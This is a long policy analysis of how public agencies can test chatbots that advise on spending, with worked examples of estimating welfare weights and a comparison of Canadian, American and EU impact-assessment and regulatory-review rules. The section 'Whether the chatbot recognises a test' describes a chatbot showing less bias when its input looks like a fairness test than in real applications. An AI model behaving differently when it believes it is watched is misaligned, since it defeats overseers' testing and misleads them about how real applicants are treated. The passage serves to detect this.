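The tester of a chatbot can write the benefits into each case instead of measuring them. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly chooses between two housing repair schemes that cost the same. The tester varies how many households each scheme would help, whether its description names group X, and which scheme comes first. The choice model gives each scheme a score, V. The probability that the chatbot chooses a scheme is proportional to exp(V), as in the method that Björkegren and colleagues applied to PROGRESA. Suppose the estimates are as follows.

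| Change to a scheme | Added to its score | Equivalent in households |
|---|---|---|
| It helps 1,000 more households | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Its description names group X | 0.4 | 800 |
| It comes first | 0.6 | 1,200 |

The label has the same effect as helping 0.4 / 0.5 × 1,000 = 800 more households. If one scheme helps 5,000 households in group X, a scheme without the label would have to help 5,800 to have an even chance of being chosen, averaged over both orders of presenting the two schemes.

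The order of the schemes affects the chatbot's choice even more than the group label does. When both schemes help the same number of households, the chatbot picks the one for group X 73% of the time if it comes first and 45% if it comes second. A tester who always put group X first would greatly overestimate the chatbot's preference for it, and one who always put it second would conclude that the chatbot disfavoured the group.

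The figure of 800 households is not yet a welfare weight, because this model adds the same bonus to schemes of every size. If the scheme for group X helps 1,000 households, the other must help 1,800, so each household in group X counts 1.8 times as much. If it helps 10,000, the ratio is only 1.08. To estimate a weight that stays the same at every size, the tester can use the logarithm of the number of households instead:

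V = β × ln(households) + γ × (1 if the description names group X)

The weight on group X is exp(γ/β). If β is 2 and γ is 0.4, a household in group X counts about 1.22 times as much as a household outside it. The tester should set some cases aside and check which model better predicts the chatbot's choices in them.

The chatbot may also use a label to infer something else, such as income. If group X is poorer on average, the chatbot might treat its members as needing repairs more. The tester can check this by stating every household's income. If the effect of the label then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, or from 800 households to 200, most of it came from inferring income from the label. That inference would be wrong for the group's richer members, so the chatbot should be given each applicant's income where the agency has it.

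Other decisions need other units. A test of a chatbot that ranks homeless people for housing could use months without a home. If 12 more months add 0.6 to a person's score and naming their ethnic group adds 0.2, then naming the group has the same effect as four more months without a home. Some traits should affect the ranking, since a wheelchair user may urgently need an accessible flat. The agency should write down which traits may count, and roughly how much, before it sees the test results.

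Consistency is worth testing too. A chatbot might prefer Ana to Ben and Ben to Carl, but Carl to Ana, and no set of weights can explain all three choices. If it chose between each pair at random, about a quarter of all trios would form such a loop. If the observed share is also close to 25%, this suggests that the chatbot's choices follow no consistent ranking, and that any single ranking based on them will be largely arbitrary.

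When a chatbot divides a budget, the tester can measure the change in each group's share. If naming group X raises a district's share of a $10 million fund from 30% to 34%, the label is worth $400,000. A useful second test is to list one district as two neighbourhoods, with the same residents and the same total need. If the list began with three districts, a chatbot that tends to give every item an equal amount would raise that district's share from a third to a half, so whoever drew up the list would partly decide who got the money.

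### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues used a related method to study what language models value in general. They estimated how highly models valued different quantities of things, including lives in various countries. They then fitted a logarithmic curve for each thing and calculated how much of one a model would treat as equal to a given amount of another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States significantly below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

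This is a good reason to test a model before it advises on spending, but it can't replace the test. Newer models have surpassed GPT-4o, and a question about lives in different countries is very different from a choice between two housing schemes. An agency can't assume that its chatbot has the same preferences as GPT-4o, or that it has none.

Exchange rates of this kind can also look misleadingly extreme. In the logarithmic formula above, a γ of 0.4 gives a weight of 1.22 when β is 2, but about 55 when β is 0.1. The bonus for the label is the same in both cases, but the second chatbot hardly responds to the number of people helped, so only a very large number can offset a small preference. Reporting only the ratio would make this look like extreme favouritism, when the bigger problem is that the chatbot largely ignores how many people are helped. Testers should therefore report β and γ as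 well as the weight.

Such preferences may also be too unstable to count as values. A chatbot that has to choose between two groups will pick one even if it has no real preference, so a habit such as favouring the first option can look like a moral view. To check for this, the tester can offer "equal" as a third answer. If the chatbot favours group X in 60% of forced choices but calls 90% of the same pairs equal when it can, the 60% is weak evidence of a general preference. The evidence is also weak if the effect of the label is 0.4 with one wording and −0.1 with another.

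This instability weakens claims about what a model values, but it doesn't excuse an agency that uses the model. If the agency's software forces a choice and always uses the wording that favours group X, the label will affect who gets the money, however the chatbot might respond to other questions. The agency should then change the prompt. For example, it could let the chatbot report ties and have an official decide those cases. If reasonable wordings keep producing different winners, the agency shouldn't use the chatbot to rank people.

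### Whether the chatbot recognises a test

A chatbot might also show less bias in a test than when it assesses a real application. Developers train chatbots to avoid openly discriminatory answers, and a bare question that compares two ethnic groups resembles a test for discrimination. A chatbot could pass many such tests and still favour one group when the applicants' ethnicity is mentioned several pages into a grant application.

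To check whether the chatbot behaves differently when it is being tested, the tester can present the same comparison both as a bare question and inside full applications in the agency's usual format. If the label has no effect in the bare questions but adds 0.4 in the applications, the agency should rely on the second result. The length of the applications might explain part of the gap, so the tester should also add a sentence to some of them saying that this is a fairness test. If that sentence alone cuts the effect from 0.4 to 0.1, the chatbot does behave differently when its input suggests a test.

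If the test finds no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may have detected that both versions were tests. Asking it isn't much help, since its answer may be wrong and the question could make it more likely to treat the applications as tests. The tester can reduce the problem by rerunning a random sample of recent applications through the same software, some unchanged and some with one trait altered. If the chatbot treats the unchanged ones much as it did the first time, it probably isn't responding differently because of the test.

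That comparison depends on good records. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. It produced materials about ChatGPT only after the court ordered it to produce more. An agency should record the model version, the full prompt and every answer at the time, because the supplier may later withdraw that version, making it impossible to rerun the question.

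The agency should also repeat the whole test before it moves to a new version of the model or changes the prompt. It should keep some of the test cases private, because a developer could train a later model on published cases, and that model might then do well on them without treating real applicants any better.

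## Impact assessments before use: who must do them and what they ask

Canada, the United States and the European Union all require public bodies to assess some of their AI systems before use. The rules cover different systems, and none directly requires public bodies to report the welfare weights.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether a person gets a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score, a recommendation or a summary. The software doesn't have to use machine learning, so a points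 formula in a spreadsheet can count.

Some systems fall outside the directive. A department doesn't have to assess software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age, or that works out costs from published prices and formulas. Research and programme evaluation are exempt, and so are systems that predate April 2020 and haven't changed significantly. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its own statute. Pilots are covered if their results contribute to decisions about real people.

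Departments fill in a questionnaire about a system when they start to design it and again before launch, and they publish the final version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as it stood in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Suppose a department wants software that calculates annual budgets for disabled people, and its answers about risk produce the scores in the last column.

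| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 |

The total of 96 is 56.8% of the maximum. Scores from 51% to 75% put a project at level III, or high impact, on a four-level scale. But a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score. The project in this example needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to qualify, which would lower its score to 81.6, or 48.3%, and move it to level II.

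Unknown answers can also lower the level, because the Secretariat tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If the department in the example doesn't know the answers behind 12 of its 96 points, it scores 84, or 49.7%, and falls to level II without any mitigation. The opposite rule would be safer, since a department that doesn't know whom its system might harm has more reason to be careful.

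The level determines what else the department has to do. The table below combines the current guidance on peer review with amendments the Government of Canada proposed in November 2024, set out in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
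| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Approval to launch | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
| Explanation | General, on a website | Also an individual one for each refusal | As level II | As level II |

The 2023 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. An official makes that decision anyway when a system only advises, so moving from level II to level III mainly changes who approves the system and how much training its users get. The step from level I to level II matters more, because no outside expert has to look at a level I system.

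The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for a review. The department chooses the reviewers, who should normally have at least five years' relevant experience and must declare any conflict of interest. They begin by checking the department's answers to the questionnaire and don't necessarily rerun the system. The department publishes their report or a summary before launch, and can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons.

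### The American rules on high-impact AI

The American rules come from memo M-25-21, which the director of OMB sent to federal agencies in April 2025. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including health, public safety, and an individual's or entity's access to critical government resources or services.

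The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits and public housing, detection of fraud against government services, and allocation of care under public health insurance. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

A system with human oversight can still meet the definition, but the phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. An official might receive a score along with a 30-page file and insist that the score was only one consideration. That claim is hard to believe if the official follows the score in 95% of cases and changes the decision when a tester changes only the score. The memo sets no such test, so agencies can interpret the phrase differently.

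For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices. They must test the AI and complete an impact assessment before launch. They must also monitor the AI in use, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public. An agency that can't inspect the inner workings of a vendor's model must still test it, for instance by sending it queries and studying the answers.

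The impact assessment has to cover:

- the AI's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data and whether they suit the purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- direct costs and expected savings
- when and how the agency will reassess the AI
- comments from a reviewer who works for the agency but did not help develop the AI
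- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. A pilot the size of HUD's, with about ten grantees, could qualify. In Canada, the same pilot would need an assessment if it affected decisions about real applicants. A chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary.

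### What agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what happened at 28 agencies it contacted.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from active use. The Department of Labor reported a single high-impact use and had paused or ended any that fell short of the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the agency was still developing its monitoring. The State Department's inventory gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

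The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. The missing update from Health and Human Services matters for public spending because the department has used AI to screen grants.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's benefits. But reclassifying a system exempts it from every practice required for high-impact uses, and the agencies did so in the same month as the deadline.

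Waivers are rare, perhaps partly because an agency that wants to avoid the required practices has little reason to seek a waiver and renew it annually if it can reclassify the system instead. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) looked at 20 agencies' compliance plans and found none that reported approving a waiver. By April 2026 FedScoop had found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review, although it had also classed the tool as not high-impact.

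Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that many of the practices date from a Biden administration memo of March 2024, so agencies had two years to prepare. Anex-Ries found it "pretty concerning" that some were still struggling to report progress.

### Europe's assessment of fundamental rights

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to a list of high-risk uses. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the law with this year's changes.

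Under Article 27, a public body must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses such a system. The body must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer. It must set out who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to a national supervisor, but it doesn't need the supervisor's approval.

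No public body has yet had to do this. The duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council (2026) amended the Act in June and July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July and in force since 27 July. The duties for listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then get more time, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities.

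A ministry that launches a benefits system on 1 December 2027 could have 32 months longer to comply than one that launches a day later. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that the delay encourages providers to bring systems to market before the deadline.

EDRi welcomes the survival of Article 27, which businesses had lobbied to remove or replace. It is less happy about a change that lets public bodies refer to parts of their data protection assessments instead of writing a new analysis. This avoids duplication where the two overlap, but a body may treat the data protection assessment as the whole assessment. The American health software that ranked patients by cost, for instance, could have handled every record lawfully, so an assessment centred on personal data might have missed its bias.

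### Three systems under three sets of rules

To compare the rules, consider three invented systems.

The first is the disability budget calculator from the example above. An assessor records what help a person needs, the software converts that record into an annual budget, and an official confirms or changes it. The second ranks flood schemes across the country by the damage each would prevent per dollar, and a minister approves the list. The third is a chatbot that summarizes each 40-page bid for a business support fund in one page, and officials use the summaries to score the bids.

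| System | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability budget calculator | Yes, unless it only applies a formula set in law | Yes, if it uses AI | Yes, if it uses AI |
| Ranking of flood schemes | Probably not | Possibly, if it uses AI | No |
| Chatbot that summarises bids | Yes | Depends on how far officials rely on the summary | Probably not |

All three sets of rules are meant to cover systems like the calculator, but two of them can exclude it. M-25-21 excludes software that follows only rules written by people, and the EU's Act has a similar exclusion. Under both, a calculator that learned its points from past budgets would need an assessment, but one with the same points chosen by a committee would not. The difference would hardly matter to a person whose budget falls by $10,000. Canada's approach is better here because it depends on whether the software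 assists or replaces judgement.

Canada has a different gap. If the government wrote the calculator's formula into regulations, the software would only be applying the law, and the department might not have to assess it. A good argument for this exemption is that someone with authority would have adopted the weights openly. But a published formula can still rely on bad records, or on a measure of need that suits some disabilities better than others.

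The flood ranking has larger effects than most individual decisions but is the least likely to get an assessment. Canada's directive protects clients, meaning individuals or businesses that deal with a department. Thousands of households gain or lose when a minister chooses between schemes, but the minister is not deciding any client's application. Canada's guide suggests voluntary compliance for systems that support policy decisions. The EU's list covers benefits for individuals but not public investment in places.

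The American definition is wider. A flood scheme affects public safety, and the definition covers entities as well as individuals, so a local authority's access to funding might count. But the definition would apply only if the ranking used AI. M-25-21 would exempt a fixed formula like CalEnviroScreen even if a federal agency used it.

Whether the chatbot needs an assessment depends largely on who is bidding and how officials use its summaries. Canada's guide lists summarising a client's information as an example of what the directive covers, so summarising a firm's bid for support should count. If government departments were bidding for next year's budget, there would be no client and probably no assessment. Under M-25-21, the summary is probably a principal basis for the decision if officials read nothing else, but probably not if they read every bid in full. The EU's list would include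 the chatbot only if it helped to decide on benefits for individuals, and even then its provider might argue that summarising is only a preparatory task.

Rules built around decisions on individuals therefore miss budgets and climate spending, most clearly in Europe and to a large extent in Canada. In the United States, the exemption for fixed formulas and the "principal basis" test are bigger obstacles to covering this spending than the focus on individuals. Cost-benefit guidance covers many of the flood schemes that impact assessments miss, but nobody has to apply it to the software that ranks those schemes.

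### A summary tool already in use

Veterans Affairs Canada uses an AI tool, similar to the chatbot, to summarise the medical and service records in disability claims. If the summary supports approval, the official can approve the claim without reading the whole file; otherwise, the official must review the whole file before refusing. The department published an assessment of the tool in February, according to the record for its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026).

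This is a sensible design because a summary that leaves out a veteran's injury should take up more of the department's time rather than deprive the veteran of a pension. Much like a low threshold, it puts avoiding wrongful refusals ahead of avoiding wrongful approvals. The department reports that it tested the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it, but its public explanation gives no error rates.

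The same safeguard would not work for bids to a fixed fund. Approving one bid leaves less money for the others, so an overly favourable summary of one bid harms the other applicants. Officials would have to read all the unsuccessful bids in full and then compare them with successful ones they had seen only in summary. It would be fairer to read a random sample of all bids in full and check whether the summaries changed the ranking.

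### Whether the questions would reveal the weights

Suppose two people each need 1,000 hours of support a year at the same hourly cost, but the budget calculator gives $40,000 to the one with a physical disability and $30,000 to the one with a psychiatric disability. It therefore values an hour of the second person's need at 0.75 of the first's. An assessment is useful here if it would reveal that ratio before launch.

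The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains several questions that come close to asking how a system weighs the people affected. The table shows the closest of these, with their American and European equivalents.

| Rules | What the agency must answer | How a complete answer could miss the 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | What criteria and operations does the system apply to clients' data? | It could list the criteria without comparing results |
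| Canada | Have you tested performance for people with different disabilities? | "Performance" could mean accuracy |
| Canada | Which groups will suffer the most significant negative effects? | It could name a group without giving an amount |
| United States | What are the possible effects on civil rights? | The agency could consider the difference lawful |
| European Union | Which groups might the system harm, and how? | It could describe the harm without comparing it with others' gains |

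The question about performance is the most promising, but its usefulness depends on how the department measures performance. If the developers trained the calculator on past budgets, and those budgets also gave people with psychiatric disabilities too little, the calculator would predict both groups' budgets accurately, and the department could truthfully report equal performance. An accuracy test would have missed the bias in the cost-based health software for the same reason.

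If a Canadian department finds a difference between groups, it must say whether the difference is justified. Answering "yes" would come close to stating how it weighs those groups. However, the questionnaire has no question about who approved the justification, so the answer may come from the project team rather than anyone with authority over the programme.

Another Canadian question covers trade-offs, but only those between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. A department could describe how it balanced speed against accuracy in its decisions and never mention trade-offs between clients. The questionnaire also asks whether the system's key decision points are linked to legislation, policy or procedures. If reviewers treated each threshold and each set of points as a decision point, this question would expose weights that nobody had adopted, but it allows only a yes or no answer.

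Unlike the other rules, M-25-21 includes a useful requirement that agencies update their assessments with "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". An agency that took this seriously would compare the calculator's predictions with people's needs, the same comparison that produced the 0.75.

Canada's proposed amendments went further in the explanations people receive after a refusal. The explanations would describe the main factors behind the result, with "scoring or weights of certain factors" as an example. That could help a person see that a factor counted against them. But a factor's weight in a formula is not a welfare weight, and one person's explanation doesn't show how the system treats anyone else.

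An agency could fill the gap by also asking how much the system recommends for each affected group when people have the same need, and who approved any difference. For the flood ranking, it could ask how much a dollar of damage counts in each district. For the chatbot, it could change one trait at a time in the bids and report the results. None of the three sets of rules would prevent an agency from publishing these answers with its assessment.

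### What completed assessments contain

There is little direct evidence about the quality of completed assessments. Article 27 has not produced any legally required assessments, and in the United States FedScoop could mostly check only whether agencies had filled in the fields. Canada's published assessments can be examined more closely.

Two of the Canadian assessments concern employment insurance. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that manages the workload of recalculating claims give a score of 30 and put it at level I, so it needed no peer review. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that reduces the backlog give a lower score of 27 but put it at level II. Both used older versions of the questionnaire, probably with different maximum scores. Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*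 (2024) describes how the government has repeatedly revised the assessment since 2019. Comparing systems therefore requires the percentage and the version as well as the score.

The written answers are more informative than the scores. The backlog tool gives priority to claims where a recalculation is more likely to change the benefit. If likelihood is all that counts, a claim with a 90% chance of changing by $5 (an expected change of $4.50) comes ahead of one with a 30% chance of changing by $500 (an expected change of $150). For the workload tool, officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, which favours people who know to ask.

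Neither rule is necessarily wrong, and a careful reader can find both in the published documents. But they appear in descriptions of how the tools work, so readers have to infer that the rules favour some claimants over others.

### Agencies that assess themselves

The main criticism of all three approaches is that the agency that wants the system also judges its risks. In Canada, the department answers several questions by rating the likely impact on people's rights, health or finances as little, moderate, high or very high, knowing that a higher rating will bring more requirements.

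Defenders of self-assessment have some good replies. The people building a system know most about it, and they can still change it easily at the design stage. If a separate office did the assessment, the developers might treat it as somebody else's paperwork. Publishing the assessment also lets outsiders dispute the answers, and a named official has to approve the system or accept its risks.

In Canada, peer reviewers also use the government's *Complete the review checklist* to check whether the documents support the department's answers and whether any errors would change the impact level. But if a department underrates its risks enough to reach level I, no peer reviewer has to check its answers. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies list peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges and risks in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*.

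In the United States, every high-impact use of AI needs an independent review, but the reviewer works for the agency that uses the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official can accept it despite the reviewer's objections. As in Canada, the review is required only after the agency has decided that the system is risky enough to need it.

European providers can also decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk in practice. They must still register that decision, but EDRi notes that the public entry no longer has to include their reasons.

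Self-assessment is a reasonable first step, since someone has to describe a system before anyone else can examine it, but it is a poor way to decide whether outside review is necessary. Canada's Secretariat could reduce this problem at little cost by sending a random sample of level I assessments to peer reviewers each year and publishing how many should have been rated higher. OMB could do the same with uses that agencies have reclassified.

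## Independent review before approval: lessons from regulatory review

Under *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993, an American agency must send the draft of a major regulation and its supporting analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before issuing the regulation. OIRA is a branch of the Office of Management and Budget, and so part of the President's staff. Most assessments of AI systems lack this step, in which someone outside the agency sees the figures before the decision and can send them back.

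### How OIRA reviews a major rule

Agencies tell OIRA which rules they are planning and which they consider "significant", and OIRA can designate others as significant. A rule is significant if, for instance, it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially change the budget of a grant or benefit programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, OIRA has reviewed 500 to 700 significant rules a year since 1994.

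For each of these rules, the agency submits the draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For rules in the $100 million class, the agency must also submit the underlying analysis and compare the rule with feasible alternatives, including improvements to the current regulation. Circular A-4 adds a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the rule, and sensitivity tests, which repeat the analysis with different values for doubtful assumptions. For the largest rules, OMB (2003) also asked for a formal analysis of the probabilities of different outcomes.

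OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule, or 45 if it has seen the same information before and nothing material has changed. The order allows an extension of up to 30 days. If OIRA has not returned the rule by the deadline, the agency may publish it.

OIRA can return a rule for further work, but it must explain why in writing and cite the part of the order it relies on. If the agency and OIRA can't agree, the President or Vice President decides. Between July 2001 and March 2002, OIRA returned more than 20 rules, most often for inadequate analysis, which was more than it returned during the entire Clinton administration, according to OMB's *2002 Report to Congress* (2002). At the usual volume of reviews, that is about one rule in 20. OIRA returned none in the following six months, perhaps because agencies had improved their analysis or begun to settle disputes earlier.

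After issuing a rule, the agency must publish its analysis, list the substantive changes made since it submitted the draft, and identify those OIRA suggested. OIRA releases the documents it exchanged with the agency and keeps a public log of its contacts with outsiders. An August 2026 entry in OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* for a rule on training scheme fees gives the date OIRA received the rule, the rule's stage, whether it is economically significant, and a link to any meetings.

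This record can miss changes made during informal review, because OIRA reviews some rules before the agency submits them and the duty to list changes starts only at submission. GAO found in 2003 that the documentation of reviews varied, and that outside parties had contacted OIRA about roughly half of the rules it significantly affected. People who lose from a rule can't ask the President to settle a dispute between OIRA and the agency, and the order gives them no right they can enforce in court.

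### Reviewers in Brussels and London

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, founded in 2015, is made up of Commission officials and outside experts. It judges the quality of impact assessments and leaves the merits of the policy to the commissioners. A negative opinion sends the assessment back for revision. After a second negative opinion, only the Commission's political leaders can decide to take the proposal forward.

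Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee draws its members from outside the civil service. It has rated departments' analyses since 2009, but it can't stop a minister from going ahead with a proposal. In November 2024 it rated the government's analysis of the Employment Rights Bill "not fit for purpose", and the bill became law in December 2025.

OIRA is therefore the most powerful of the three and the least independent. Because it reviews the policy as well as the analysis, outsiders may find it hard to tell which one it objected to. A reviewer of advisory systems would do better to assess only the evidence, as the European and British bodies do.

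### How often the analysis shows who gains and who loses

The 1993 order tells agencies to consider "distributive impacts" and equity. Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser (2014), in *The Role of Distribution in Regulatory Analysis and Decision Making*, checked whether agencies did this in a dozen major regulations from 2009 to 2011, most of them environmental. The agencies provided little information on distribution, and often noted only that a rule would not harm the health of children, minorities or people on low incomes.

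A dozen rules is a small sample, but larger samples show the same pattern. *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation* (Cecot and Hahn, 2022) examined 907 cost-benefit analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU between 2016 and 2020. Only three, two American and one from the EU, estimated net benefits for a subgroup, so virtually none would help a regulator judge whether a rule leaves a particular group better or worse off overall. Five British analyses used distributional weights, mainly for policies that move income between richer and poorer households.

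Independence does not by itself produce distributional analysis. The European and British reviewers are more independent of policymakers than OIRA is, but the analyses they receive cover distributional effects no better.

This is partly because agencies look at benefits and forget costs. *An Equity Blindspot* observes that even the Environmental Protection Agency, whose analyses are relatively complete, rarely asks how much of a rule's cost falls on disadvantaged groups. Suppose a rule saves a poor household $50 a year in medical bills by making the air cleaner, but adds $80 a year to its electricity bill. The household loses $30 a year, but an analysis that covers only the benefits of cleaner air will show a gain.

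Officials may also not want to know how a rule affects different groups. The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Distributional Impacts in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014) summarises the explanation Robinson and colleagues found most promising: policymakers choose the most efficient option so long as it doesn't harm vulnerable people. Policymakers may also fear that figures for each group would provoke opposition and delay the rule. Robinson and colleagues nevertheless called the neglect of these effects "disturbing".

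Another, more forgivable reason is that a regulation usually imposes its costs on firms first, and Robinson points out that little is known about how far firms pass these on through higher prices, lower wages or smaller returns to investors. This is less of a problem for spending software, because the agency knows who applied, whom the system recommended and how much they got. It can therefore produce results by group from its own records. The main gap in those records is people who never applied.

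### What changed in 2025 and 2026

President Trump has widened OIRA's reach and shortened some of its reviews. In February 2025, an executive order extended OIRA review to the independent regulatory agencies, which the 1993 order had exempted. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) tells these agencies to submit their rules at every stage. The White House's *Executive Order 12866*, as amended, still exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

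In October 2025 OIRA issued a memorandum, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, on rules that remove or loosen regulation. OIRA will normally review these rules within 28 days, or within 14 if the agency considers the existing regulation unlawful on its face. OIRA also urges agencies to repeal unlawful regulations without asking for public comment, and lets them presume that deregulation needs no separate consultation with states or tribes. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports that some legal scholars and regulatory experts seriously questioned whether skipping the usual procedure is lawful or wise.

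The memorandum also encourages agencies to count benefits they can't quantify, such as greater private freedom. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, objects that this risks counting the same benefit twice. If a rule stops people from buying a product they like, the agency should already have counted that loss as a cost of the rule. An agency that repeals the rule can count the avoided loss as a saving, but shouldn't add "freedom of choice" as a separate benefit.

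Shapiro (2025) argues in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the memorandum in effect requires OIRA to overlook the costs when deregulation is costly. The memorandum's text does not go that far, since in it OIRA tells agencies to quantify effects wherever they can. But a reviewer with 14 days has little chance to check whether they did.

A reviewer of advisory systems should not review proposed cuts more quickly than proposed spending. In the humanities case, Fox used ChatGPT to cancel grants, so a quicker review for cuts would have weakened the check on the decisions that contained the mistakes.

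### Why advice on spending escapes review

OIRA reviews rules, and the order defines a rule as a statement of general applicability and future effect that an agency intends to have the force of law. Retraining a model or changing its threshold usually involves no such statement.

Suppose software recommends a payment of $3,000 a year for every family that scores above 0.5, and the agency raises the threshold to 0.6. If 20,000 families lose the payment, $60 million a year stays in the budget or goes to someone else, and OIRA never learns of the change. If the agency had written the threshold into a regulation, the change would probably have counted as significant, because it alters a benefit programme's budget. Even then, the agency might have avoided the full analysis of alternatives, since $60 million is below the $100 million mark.

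The analysis would also have shown little about the families, because the $60 million would have cancelled out as a transfer. The official totals have long left out transfer rules. The Cato Institute noted in 2003 that agencies did not send OMB cost and benefit estimates for these rules. According to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* (2013), six major transfer rules imposed $1.4 billion in costs and 25.7 million hours of paperwork in fiscal year 2012.

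Leiserson's proposed exemption would also end OIRA's substantive review of tax and transfer rules, including those for Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid and SNAP. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, who think economic analysis can still help policymakers judge whether a rule's compliance costs are worth paying. But someone outside the agency should check that analysis, because an agency that chooses its own analysis can leave out the group that the rule makes worse off.

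Spending also attracts less public attention than regulation. In 2023, OMB received 4,492 comments on its draft circular about regulation and 50 on the one about spending. Robinson suggests that industries fight regulations because they pay the costs directly, whereas the costs of federal spending are harder to see. Families who have dropped in a ranking they have never seen are even less likely to comment.

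### What the reviewer should receive

The file for an advisory system can follow the file for a major rule quite closely.

| In the file | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Baseline: what the current method recommends for the same applicants | Who gains and who loses from the change |
| At least two alternatives, one of them a simple formula | Whether another version would do as well or better |
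| Totals under several weightings, including none, with switching values | Whether the choice depends on a disputed weight |
| Money, refusals and errors for each affected group, compared at equal need | Whether the system gives some groups' needs less weight |
| The name of the official who approved each weight and threshold | Whether someone with authority chose them |
| A working copy of the system and a set of past cases | Whether the agency's figures are right |

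Suppose a fund pays for home insulation and an agency wants to replace its points formula with a model. The table gives the lifetime savings on energy bills, in millions of dollars, for households with incomes of $20,000 and $60,000. The last four columns apply the standard weight formula with a reference income of $60,000. All three options cost the same.

| Option | Savings at $20,000 | Savings at $60,000 | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 2 |
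|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current formula | 12 | 20 | 32 | 56 | 70.1 | 128 |
| Proposed model | 8 | 30 | 38 | 54 | 63.4 | 102 |
| Revised model | 11 | 26 | 37 | 59 | 71.9 | 125 |

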